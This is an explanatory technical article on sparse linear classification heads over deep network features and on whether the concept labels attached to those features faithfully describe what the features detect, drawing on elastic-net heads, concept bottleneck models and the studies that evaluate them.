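# Sparse linear heads on deep features and the faithfulness of feature labels

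## What a sparse linear head is and what its explanation claims

A sparse linear head is a final layer for a neural network in which the score for each class depends on only a few of the numbers that the rest of the network computes. Researchers build such heads so that a person can read a prediction as a short weighted sum, with a word or phrase beside each term. The sum is exact because it is the calculation the layer performs. The words are added separately, usually by an automatic procedure, and may not describe the terms correctly.

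### Backbone, features and head

A network that sorts images into classes has two parts. The larger part, the backbone, is a trained network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers. Each number in the list is a deep feature. Nobody decides beforehand what a given deep feature should measure. Training adjusts the backbone until the features are jointly useful, and a single feature may end up responding to feathers, to a texture, or to a mixture for which no word exists. The smaller part is the head. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the score of one class:

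score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here aⱼ is the value of feature j on the input, wⱼ is its weight for the class, and b is the bias. The product wⱼaⱼ is the feature's contribution to the class score. Each class has its own weights and bias, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, call the two parts of the network the "deep feature extractor" and the "decision layer". To examine the network, they look at how the decision layer combines the features, since that step is simple enough to inspect directly.

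Although a linear head is simple, a full description of it can be long. An ordinary head is dense, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero. In the ResNet-50 image network that Wong and colleagues studied, 2,048 deep features feed each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which makes over two million weights. Reading only the largest weights would miss much of what this head does. When Wong and colleagues restricted it to the ten deep features with the largest weights, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 58.5%, while the remaining features alone reached 55.2%. With a sparse head on the same backbone, the top ten features alone reached 69.8%, against 72.2% for the whole head, and the remaining features reached only 10.8%.

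Wong and colleagues fitted that head with the elastic net, which sets most weights to exactly zero, and found that about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. For each class, someone then has to read and work out the meaning of about 20 features instead of 2,048. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the related point that a linear model with hundreds of features and complex interactions is no longer easy to interpret, even though each weight still has a clear mathematical role.

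### The cardinal example

Suppose a sparse linear head for the class "cardinal", a North American songbird, has a bias of −3.0 and uses three features, each either on (1) or off (0). It classifies an image as a cardinal when the score is above zero. Photographs A and B both show a red bird with a conical beak, and the features with those labels are on for both. The third feature, labelled "water", is off for A and on for B.

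| Term | Weight | Contribution, photograph A | Contribution, photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | – | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| "red plumage" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "conical beak" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "water" | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Score | – | 0.5 (accepted) | −0.5 (rejected) |

Someone who asks why the head turned down photograph B will get the answer "rejected because of water". That sentence makes two claims.

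The arithmetic claim is that the third feature was on and contributed −1.0, and that without this contribution the score would have been 0.5 and the head would have accepted the image. This is true by construction, and anyone who has the weights and feature values can check it. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, stress this advantage over tools such as LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour around one input. That model is an approximation and may be a bad one, whereas the contributions in a linear head are the terms the head adds to compute its score.

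The naming claim is that the third feature is on when the picture contains water and off when it doesn't. The formula provides no evidence for or against this, since replacing the label "water" with "feature 3" changes no number in the table. The only way to test the claim is to compare the feature's values on pictures with and without water. If the feature in fact responds to blue backgrounds, the explanation is false, even though the score is still −0.5.

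One such case occurred in the ImageNet model that Oikarinen and colleagues built. The model classified a picture of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat, and the feature labelled "a hat" had the high value of 2.70. When the researchers set that value to zero, the prediction changed to "strainer". The intervention confirmed the arithmetic half of "poke bonnet because of a hat", but the naming half was wrong for that picture.

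Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates two properties that people tend to conflate when they call linear models transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Sparsity helps with simulatability, but decomposability requires inputs that a person can interpret individually, and Lipton notes that this rules out some models with "anonymous features". Deep features are anonymous until somebody names them, so a sparse head on a backbone can be simulatable without being decomposable. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) draws a similar line between a linear model's formula and its interpretation, since one can apply the formula to data that nobody has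 interpreted.

Even if every label were correct, the weights of a linear model would still depend on which other features it includes, as Lipton warns. For example, an association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Likewise, the weight of −1.0 on "water" applies to this head with these three features and is not a finding about cardinals. The arithmetic also covers only the last step. Oikarinen and colleagues concede that their network remains mostly a black box up to the layer that produces the named features, so the exact sum does not explain how the pixels of photograph B switched on the third feature.

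### Real feature values

Features in working systems usually take a range of values rather than being on or off. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. A value of 2.70 therefore means 2.7 standard deviations above average, and zero means an average value, not an absent concept. Below-average values are negative, so they raise the score when multiplied by a negative weight. In one of their examples, the model recognises a red-headed woodpecker mainly from the feature "a red head", with further support from a low value of "a rosy breast". The explanation displays this low value as "NOT a rosy breast". For this display to be accurate, the label must be right about what both high and low values mean, because a feature could respond reliably to rosy breasts and still take low values for reasons unrelated to their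 absence.

When a model has many classes, a feature helps one class beat another only by contributing more to its score. In the same ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" has strong connections to both "orange" and "lemon", so it raises both scores and does little to distinguish the two. Features for orange and yellow colours distinguish them. A chart of the largest contributions to the winning class can therefore be exact but omit why that class beat its nearest competitor.

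### Where the labels come from

Automatic naming of image features relies heavily on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its own text, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. CLIP can then score the similarity of any image and any phrase, so a program can rate a million photographs for "red plumage" without a human annotator. The score measures how well the phrase fits as a text for the image, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the image contains what the phrase describes.

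**Description after training.** This approach leaves the backbone's features unchanged and labels them after the head is trained. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse head, then used two methods to examine the features it had selected. LIME finds the image regions or words that most strongly activate a feature, and feature visualisation synthesises an image that activates it as much as possible. The output is a set of pictures or a word cloud, which a person then has to put into words. For the ImageNet class "quill", for instance, the researchers tentatively identified a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background. CLIP-Dissect, a later tool, replaces the human viewer by using CLIP to match a feature's activations to phrases from a fixed list.

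**Training towards a chosen concept.** The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose the concepts first, then train a layer to compute a score for each one and let the head predict the class from those scores alone. The training labels may come from people. For example, CUB, a widely used dataset of bird photographs, has annotations for 312 attributes such as wing colour and head pattern. Such annotations are expensive, so many systems use surrogate labels, which are concept annotations from another model. Oikarinen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 propose the concepts, trained each feature to rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its phrase, and discarded any feature that matched CLIP's scores too weakly on held-out images. This filter does not test whether the features match what the images show.

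**A sparse autoencoder can discover features, which are then named.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector of deep features from a larger set of units, called latents, while a penalty keeps most latents at or near zero on any one input. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, 768 numbers per image patch become 8,192 latents. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because single units of a network often respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) found that latents were on average easier to describe than the original units.

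Latents have no names when training ends, so Cunningham and colleagues asked a language model to describe each latent from text samples that activated it, then to predict its activations on other samples from the description alone. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The descriptions of the first five latents of one layer read equally well as labels, but their scores ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a description that combined the number 5 with personal names and some nouns.

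For images, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features. Each latent adds a vector in a fixed direction when the autoencoder rebuilds the input. They compared that direction with the CLIP vectors of the 20,000 most frequent English words and named the latent after the closest one. They then fitted a sparse linear head to the named latents. They acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee latents that make sense to people, but their method gives every latent a name, including those that no word fits.

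A researcher may have chosen the label "water" in the cardinal head after seeing lakes in the photographs that activate the feature most strongly. Alternatively, a training procedure may have pushed the feature towards CLIP's scores for "water", or "water" may have been the closest entry in a word list. The table of contributions would be the same in each case, but the reasons to believe the label would be quite different.

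### Label faithfulness

Label faithfulness is the closeness of the match between a feature's values and the presence of what its label names, on the inputs for which people use the model. It is a matter of degree. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a related formal definition for a whole layer of concept scores. Let x be an input from the actual task, c its true concept values, f the backbone and π the layer that turns deep features into concept scores. The layer is faithful if its parameters minimise the expected loss

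E[ L( π(f(x)), c ) ]

where L measures the disagreement between scores and truth, and the average runs over the inputs and concepts of the task itself. Taken literally, this asks for the best layer that the backbone permits. If the backbone has discarded the shape of the beak, the best available score for "conical beak" would satisfy the definition and still be a poor guide to beaks. For a person who reads explanations, the size of the remaining error matters more than whether some other setting of the layer could have reduced it.

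The definition deliberately leaves out the class prediction. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly. It can be high even when the labels are unfaithful, and a model with faithful labels can still make errors. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, give the example of a model that wrongly detects a necktie in a photograph of a celebrity and uses it to tell men from women, so its answer may be right although its explanation is wrong. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used random strings of letters as concept names, and linear models of this type still exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues found images on which the active concepts looked correct but the prediction was wrong because the head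 gave those concepts unsuitable weights, as when the model took a grasshopper for a cricket.

"Faithfulness" has another common use in this field. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reserves "mechanistic faithfulness" for explanations that identify computations the original model actually uses, and treats the meaning of a feature as a separate matter with its own tests. The contributions in a linear head meet the mechanistic standard for the last step because they are the computation in that step, but this does not guarantee that the feature labels are correct. The paper describes a feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, and rates a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. The label "water" would be weakly supported if it rested on a few photographs of lakes chosen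 because the feature was on, since those photographs give no information about lakes on which the feature stayed off or dry scenes that may have switched it on.

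## Fitting a sparse head to unnamed network features

Wong and colleagues produced the ImageNet head with about 20 features per class without using any information about what the features mean. They left the trained network unchanged, treated its deep features as a table of numbers, and fitted a new final layer to the table with a standard statistical method.

### The elastic net

The procedure first standardises each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, a feature's scale would affect the outcome, because the method penalises large weights and a feature with a narrow range needs a larger weight to make the same contribution as one with a wide range.

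The elastic net then chooses the weights. For a single numerical target, it solves

minimise (1/2N) Σᵢ (b + w·aᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ [ α Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ wⱼ² ]

where N is the number of training examples, aᵢ is the list of feature values for example i, yᵢ is the target, and w and b are the weights and bias. The first part measures the error of the fit. The part in square brackets is a penalty on the weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between two terms. In classification, a logistic loss replaces the squared error and the penalty stays the same.

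The absolute-value (L1) term produces the zeros. It adds the same penalty for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a feature that improves the fit by less than this penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. The squared (L2) term adds almost no penalty for a weight close to zero, so it shrinks weights but does not remove them.

Suppose three standardised features are uncorrelated and would have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 without a penalty. With the L1 penalty alone (α = 1), the fit subtracts λ from each weight, stopping at zero.

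| Penalty strength λ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0.2 the head has dropped feature 3, and the first weight is now four times the second instead of twice. The contributions of a sparse head are still exact terms of its sum, but the penalty has distorted them as a measure of how strongly each feature is associated with the class.

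The L2 term matters when features are correlated. If two features are nearly identical, the L1 penalty is the same for a weight of 1 on one of them as for a weight of 0.5 on each. The L2 penalty is smaller for the even split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². Wong and colleagues note that highly correlated features therefore enter the head together, and that the L2 term also guarantees a single best solution. Anyone describing the features for a class may thus find near duplicates in the list. The effect is probably modest if α is close to 1, as in Wong and colleagues' timing tests, which used 0.99.

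### Choosing one head from the path

Each value of λ sets one compromise between accuracy and sparsity, and nobody knows in advance which is best, so Wong and colleagues computed 100 heads for each problem. They started from the smallest λ at which every weight is zero and lowered it in equal steps on a logarithmic scale to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. This sequence of heads, called the regularisation path, begins with a head that uses no features and becomes steadily denser.

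The researchers set aside 10% of the training data and measured every head's accuracy on it. They chose the sparsest head whose accuracy was no more than 5% below the best. They present the 5% threshold as an example that users can change. A stricter threshold would keep more features, each of which would need a description.

The path also ranks the features by importance, since those that enter early are, informally, the ones that help accuracy most when only a few are allowed. In the examples that Wong and colleagues plotted, the early features seemed to match the object better than the late ones, though this was a judgement by eye on a few classes.

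Existing software could not compute a whole path at the scale of ImageNet, with over a million images and 2,048 features. The standard package, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time and is hard to run in parallel on a graphics card. Wong and colleagues wrote a replacement, glm-saga, that works on batches of examples. It stores the most recent gradient for each example, the direction in which the weights should move, and uses these gradients to reduce the noise in each new step. Storing full gradients for a million images would take too much memory, but in a linear model they can be reconstructed from one number per example and class. After each step, the program shrinks the weights and sets the small ones to exactly zero.

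On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, glm-saga computed a path in 33 minutes, while glmnet took 776. On 1,000 images, glmnet was faster, taking 2 minutes to glm-saga's 9. Because glm-saga ran on a graphics card and glmnet on a six-core processor, the times show the practical difference in speed, not the effect of the algorithm alone. On ImageNet, glm-saga computed the full path in about six hours, which made it feasible to examine the entire range of heads before choosing one.

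### What sparsity bought

In the ImageNet results in the previous section, the ten largest weights account for most of what the sparse head does and for much less of what the dense head does. Wong and colleagues ran the same test on other tasks. Places-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of scene. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative, and the toxicity tasks use comments from Wikipedia. The text tasks used BERT, a language network, as the backbone. One of the image networks was adversarially trained, meaning that it was trained on images whose pixels had been altered slightly to mislead it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with all features and then with only the top ten (images) or top five (text).

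| Task | Dense, all | Dense, top only | Sparse, all | Sparse, top only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard network | 74.03 | 58.46 | 72.24 | 69.78 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.23 | 28.99 | 59.99 | 45.82 |
| Places-10, standard network | 83.30 | 83.60 | 77.40 | 77.40 |
| SST sentiment | 91.51 | 53.10 | 90.37 | 90.37 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 55.35 | 82.47 | 82.33 |
| Severely toxic comments | 71.53 | 50.00 | 67.57 | 50.00 |

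The sentiment task is the clearest example of how the largest weights in a dense head can mislead. The dense head did little better than guessing when it used only its five most heavily weighted features, and it still reached 91.28%, almost the same as the full head, when those five were removed. Its second most prominent feature for positive sentiment responded to negative words.

Some of the sparse head's advantage follows from its construction, because keeping the top five features of a head that has only a handful keeps nearly all of it. The table also shows exceptions to this advantage. On Places-10, the dense head lost no accuracy when it was cut to ten features, and the sparse head was about six percentage points less accurate than the dense one. On severely toxic comments, the sparse head's top five features did no better than chance, so this head also depended on lower-ranked features.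 The number of features a reader must look at varies from task to task.

A sparse head is also a different classifier from the dense head it replaces, so the contributions it assigns to features may not explain the original network's predictions, even though both heads use the same features.

### Could people predict the model from its features?

Wong and colleagues also tested whether a sparse head helps people predict what the model will do. They built 1,000 tasks for the sparse head and 1,000 for the dense one, with ten tasks per head for each of 100 ImageNet classes. In each task, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw pictures of five features that the head used for a class and the importance of each, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the pictures. The correct answer was the photograph to which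 the model gave the highest probability for the class.

Five workers did each task, and the researchers took a majority vote weighted by the workers' stated confidence. The vote was right in 63.02% of tasks for the sparse head and 35.61% for the dense head, the latter close to the 33.33% expected from guessing. The workers might have succeeded by guessing the class and picking a photograph of it, so the researchers looked separately at tasks where the correct photograph belonged to another class. Accuracy on those tasks was still higher for the sparse head (57.33%) than for the dense head (30.64%).

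The pictures were synthetic feature visualisations from the adversarially trained network. Wong and colleagues explain that visualisations of standard networks are often hard to read and that adversarially trained networks tend to have features closer to what people see. The sparse head in the study had an accuracy of 57.65% and used an average of 39.18 features per class. The workers were able to predict the behaviour of this adversarially trained network, not that of the more accurate standard network, which used about 20 features per class.

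Two other choices limit the result. The researchers drew the five pictures at random from features with more than 5% of the largest weight. Five is about an eighth of the features the sparse head used for a typical class, but probably a far smaller share of those the dense head used. The workers may have failed on the dense head because its features were harder to read, or because they saw too few of them. The three photographs also came from well-separated positions in the model's ranking, so the workers never had to judge a close case like the two cardinal photographs.

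The study is indirect evidence about feature labels because it used no labels. A worker can see that a swirl of brown strokes resembles one photograph more than another without having a word for it. The 63% result shows that the pictures carried information about the model's behaviour, but not whether anyone could have turned them into accurate phrases.

### Where descriptions enter

Wong and colleagues used three methods to get from a feature to something a person can describe, and these differ in how much of the feature's behaviour they cover.

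For text, the researchers applied LIME to every sentence in the validation data to estimate how much each word raised or lowered the feature's value. They averaged each word's estimates over all the sentences that contained it, and displayed the 30 words with the highest averages as a word cloud. The cloud therefore reflects the whole validation set instead of a few chosen sentences. But averaging discards context, so a feature that responds to "good" only after "not" would be hard to recognise from the cloud.

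Images are not already divided into units the way text is divided into words, so the researchers ranked the test images by the feature's value, divided the highest-ranked one into regions, and used LIME to find the regions that mattered most. Their figures show one image per feature, which they found representative of what more images would have shown. Feature visualisation needs no photograph, but on standard networks it tends to produce fine, high-frequency patterns, so the researchers used a software library that suppresses them.

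The word clouds proved useful on a model that classifies comments as toxic. In the sparse version of this model, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for features that counted towards toxicity. In the dense version they made up only 7.5%, even among the ten features with the largest weights. A second model, trained to remove this bias, had such words in 43% of the clouds for features that counted against toxicity. To test this, the researchers added the word "christianity" to sentences that the second model's sparse version had correctly classified as toxic, which changed the classification in 74.4% of cases. The original dense version classified the same altered sentences as non-toxic in 62.2% of cases. The clouds had therefore identified a real sensitivity, much of which was also present in the original model.

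For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe the features. This study used a standard network, not the adversarially trained one from the prediction task. For each head, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a feature with substantial weight for both. They showed workers the three images from each class that activated the feature most strongly, along with the class names. In a sample task, the classes were "marimba" and "ice lolly". Workers said whether the six images had a pattern in common, described it in their own words, and judged for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. The researchers used two classes because six pictures of marimbas would have many things in common unrelated to the feature.

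Workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse head than for the dense one, and they attributed a smaller fraction of the patterns to the surroundings. Their descriptions most often mentioned colour and shape. The sparse head thus seems to select features that are easier to describe, although both heads choose from the same 2,048.

Many features remained unnamed. Workers saw no common pattern in some pairs, and the study could not include features that served only one class or had small weights. Each described feature had several descriptions, because each worker wrote a separate one and the researchers displayed them together as a word cloud. All of these descriptions were based on only six images with very high feature values. Wong and colleagues later changed the model's predictions by editing images according to some of the descriptions, but they did not measure how well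 each description matched its feature across the dataset.

### Five features per class

Norrenbrock and colleagues have since reduced the number of features to about five per class. Unlike the procedure above, their designs change the features as well as the head.

The first design, the SLDD-Model, appeared in *Take 5* (2023). Training starts with an ordinary dense network and an added loss term that encourages the features to differ. A sparse layer then selects a small set of features and connects each class to at most five of them. Finally, the network trains further with these connections in place. *DINO-QPM* (2026), which applies a later version of the approach to visual foundation models, explains that the features become more interpretable because they adapt to the connections forced on them.

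With 50 features in total instead of 2,048, the SLDD-Model was between 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the dense ResNet-50. The limit on the total matters for naming as much as the limit per class. When *Take 5* left the total unrestricted, the models used 912 different features, or 719 with the additional loss term, and many of these were specific to a class. A feature that only one class uses may be little more than a detector for that class, and saying that an image was classified as a cardinal because the cardinal feature was active is a poor explanation. Sharing features between classes avoids this, but each label then has to hold for every class that uses the feature. If 1,000 classes each use five features from the same 50, each feature is used by 100 classes on average.

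*Q-SENN* (2023) simplifies the weights too. Each feature counts for a class, counts against it, or has no effect. In the cardinal head, the weights 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 would become plus, plus and minus, so a reader would no longer need to compare their sizes. Q-SENN still uses glm-saga to fit the sparse layer, but the fit takes less time because the weights can be less precise. In nine comparisons with the SLDD-Model, Q-SENN had equal accuracy in one and higher accuracy in the others, by up to 3.5 percentage points.

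*QPM* (2025) introduced the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, which replaces the elastic net with a quadratic program, an optimisation whose objective can include products of two variables. With an elastic net, the number of features per class depends on the penalty and varies between classes. QPM fixes the number at five. The quadratic program selects the features and assigns them to classes, treating each feature as either in or out. The network then trains further under that assignment, as in the SLDD-Model. *QPM* reports a smaller loss of accuracy against the dense baseline than earlier compact models had, and claims that its descriptions of whole classes are easier to interpret than those of earlier models, even on ImageNet.

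*CHiQPM* (2025) adds hierarchical explanations. When the evidence does not clearly favor one class, the model can move up the hierarchy and return a set of related classes. It uses conformal prediction to set how far it moves, a method that uses held-out data to make such sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *CHiQPM* claims the best accuracy so far among compact models that return a single class, but the comparisons are its designers' own.

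A short list of features is easier to describe, but the last stage of training changes what the features respond to, so names given before it may no longer fit. For one example model, *Take 5* related the selected features to the attributes annotated in the CUB bird photographs. This gives a feature a candidate name from a fixed vocabulary and some measure of how well the name fits, but it requires a dataset whose images already have attribute annotations. ImageNet has no such annotations, which is why Wong and colleagues had used crowd workers.

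## Building a head on concepts named in advance

The designers of a concept bottleneck model name its concepts before training, so whether a score measures the named concept depends largely on the labels used to train the concept layer. These labels may come from people, CLIP or an object detector.

### Labels from people

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of a standard image network to have one unit per concept and added a loss that trains each unit to match the human annotation for its concept. A final stage predicts the class or grade from these units alone. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays through ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 bird species in the CUB photographs through 112 attributes.

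The two stages can be trained in three ways. Independent training fits the final stage to the annotators' concept values, sequential training fits it to the model's own concept scores, and joint training adjusts both stages together. Joint training lets the concept scores move away from their annotations when this helps the class prediction. On CUB, joint training had a class error of 19.9%, compared with about 24% for the other two methods and 17.5% for an ordinary network.

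Koh and colleagues also checked the concept scores against annotations on held-out images. The average error per concept on CUB was about 3% with all three methods. When they trained linear classifiers to predict the same concepts from an ordinary network's features, the error was 9.3%.

The 3% figure needs a qualification because the researchers replaced CUB's noisy original annotations with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets that label, even one whose wings are hidden behind a branch. If the held-out images carry the same species-level labels, a feature can do well by recognising crows without finding any wings. The X-ray annotations don't have this problem, because they describe individual images. The researchers also caution more generally that a model that has learned accidental correlations can have high concept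 accuracy on a skewed validation set.

### Concept directions from other data

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that the concepts can come from a different dataset, which removes the need to annotate the training images. They leave the backbone unchanged. For each concept they take 50 pairs of images, with and without the concept, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups in the space of deep features. The vector c perpendicular to the boundary is the concept's direction. The concept score of an image x is then

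⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖²

which measures how far the feature vector f(x) extends in that direction. A sparse linear head, fitted with an elastic net penalty, predicts the class from these scores.

For skin lesions, a head built on eight concepts from a separate dermatology dataset nearly matched the original network. It had a 0.947 chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, compared with 0.963 for the original. Its weights also agreed with medical knowledge, since it used irregular streaks as evidence of malignancy and regular streaks as evidence against it. However, a sensible weight on "irregular streaks" is only indirect evidence that the feature detects them.

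A second version needs no annotated images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and collected its parts, properties, materials and broader categories. They then encoded each phrase with CLIP's text encoder and used the resulting vector as the concept's direction. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, this works only if the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, because the text vectors have no meaning in another network's feature space.

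On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original model had an accuracy of 70.1%. The post-hoc model reached 52.0% with concepts from annotated images and 60.0% with CLIP's text concepts. To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second linear predictor that uses the backbone's unnamed features to make up for what the concepts miss. This hybrid reached 69.1%, but part of each class score then comes from those unnamed features. They report that the correction mostly changes predictions the concept model gets wrong, and acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. They also warn that CLIP handles everyday concepts such as "thorns" better than specialised ones such as "blue whitish veils", a feature of some melanomas.

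### The label-free pipeline

Oikarinen and colleagues designed their label-free model to work with any backbone and without concept annotations. They gave GPT-3 three prompts for every class, asking for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its broader categories. Each prompt included two worked examples, and they ran it twice to reduce random variation. For "scuba diver", GPT-3's list of features included flippers and a diving tank. Because of the question about surroundings, the head can legitimately use concepts that aren't part of the object. For CUB, they used only the question about important features.

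Five filters then reduce the list. The table shows each rule and its effect in one run for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. That run started with 177 proposals.

| Filter | Removes a concept if | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Similarity to classes | its text similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | "a cat", "vehicle" | 164 |
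| Duplication | its text similarity to another kept concept exceeds 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Presence in the data | its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Projection | its trained feature matches CLIP's scores below 0.45 | "a wheel", "a bed" | 142 |

The second filter prevents explanations such as "a cat because it is a cat". The cut-off in the fourth filter is 0.25 for CIFAR, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes. The researchers chose the cut-offs mainly by trial and error.

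The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that do not occur in the training images, but it removed "legs" for CIFAR-10, which contains horses, deer, dogs and cats. CLIP's scores for the word were too low on these images, and the researchers note that its scores tend to be low on such small pictures. Wrongly removing a concept only leaves the model with one fewer, but the filter also keeps phrases that don't describe the images if CLIP scores them highly enough.

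**Training the features.** Each concept feature is a weighted sum of all the backbone's deep features. To find the weights, the researchers first compute CLIP's similarity between every training image and every concept phrase. For one concept, let pᵢ be CLIP's similarity for image i and qᵢ the new feature's value on that image, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

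sim(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ³pᵢ³ / ( √(Σᵢ qᵢ⁶) · √(Σᵢ pᵢ⁶) )

summed over the concepts. This is the cosine similarity between the two lists after cubing every entry, hence the name "cosine cubed". It ranges from −1 to 1.

Cubing gives more weight to images with extreme values. An image with a value of 3 on both lists adds 9 times as much to an ordinary dot product as an image with a value of 1 on both, and 729 times as much after cubing. Cubing also keeps each value's sign, so an image that is far below average on one list and far above on the other still lowers the similarity. The researchers tested the function by using it to name the output units of an ImageNet network, where each unit's correct name is its class. The cubed version chose the correct class for 63% of units on average, compared with 10% for the plain cosine.

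Training stops when the similarity on held-out images begins to fall, and the fifth filter then drops every concept whose similarity is below 0.45. Because the similarity uses cubed values, a feature can pass this filter while agreeing poorly with CLIP on images in the middle of the range. The head still multiplies the feature's values on those images by the same weight as on any others.

The last step is to fit the head with the elastic net from the previous section, using Wong and colleagues' glm-saga and α = 0.99. The researchers chose λ to leave between 25 and 35 nonzero weights per class. The ImageNet model has about 4,500 concepts and 34,550 nonzero weights out of a possible 4.5 million.

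### Accuracy with named concepts

The natural comparison is with a head of the same sparsity fitted directly to the unnamed features. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary dense network | Sparse head, unnamed features | Sparse head, label-free concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| CUB | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
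| Places365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

Using named concepts lowers accuracy by about two percentage points on CUB and ImageNet and raises it on the other three datasets, probably because of the backbones. The CUB and ImageNet backbones were already trained on those classes, so a few of their unnamed features separate the classes well. The CIFAR backbone is CLIP's image encoder, and the Places365 backbone was trained on ImageNet. Their features are more general, and a concept layer derived from the class names can combine many of them into a few that suit the task. The head's 25 to 35 inputs per class are themselves dense sums, so the model as a whole is less sparse than its head.

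Accuracy is also a poor check on the filters. Without the fifth filter, which removes features that fail the method's own test of interpretability, the ImageNet model had 82 more concepts but nearly the same accuracy (71.88%, compared with 71.89% with all five).

### What stands behind "all features interpretable"

Oikarinen and colleagues compare their method with earlier ones in a table. The column "All features interpretable" has a "Yes" for the label-free model, Koh and colleagues' original and the post-hoc version without the correction, and a "No" for the hybrid version. The column seems to record whether the design assigns a concept to every input to the head. How well the features match those concepts has to be tested, and the evidence consists of the 0.45 filter, some example explanations and a user study. The final conference version does not include the user study, which the researchers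 added after the deadline.

The study had two parts, both on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, three workers rated each of the 4,505 concept features of the ImageNet model. They saw the ten validation images with the highest values for the feature and rated from 1 to 5 how accurately its label matched them. For comparison, other workers rated the 2,048 unnamed features of the backbone, which the naming tool CLIP-Dissect had labeled.

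The concept features received an average rating of 3.91, and the backbone features 3.65. Workers agreed or strongly agreed with the label in 76.4% of ratings for the concept features, against 65.2% for the backbone. They disagreed in 13.5% of ratings for the concept features, so "all" is probably not literally true. Four of the researchers repeated the exercise on 100 features per model without knowing which model each feature came from. They were stricter than the workers but also rated the concept features higher, with an average of 3.66 against 3.30.

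This is evidence about the labels, because people compared them with pictures. But the workers saw only the images on which each feature had its highest values, so the evidence has the same weakness as the lake photographs in the cardinal example.

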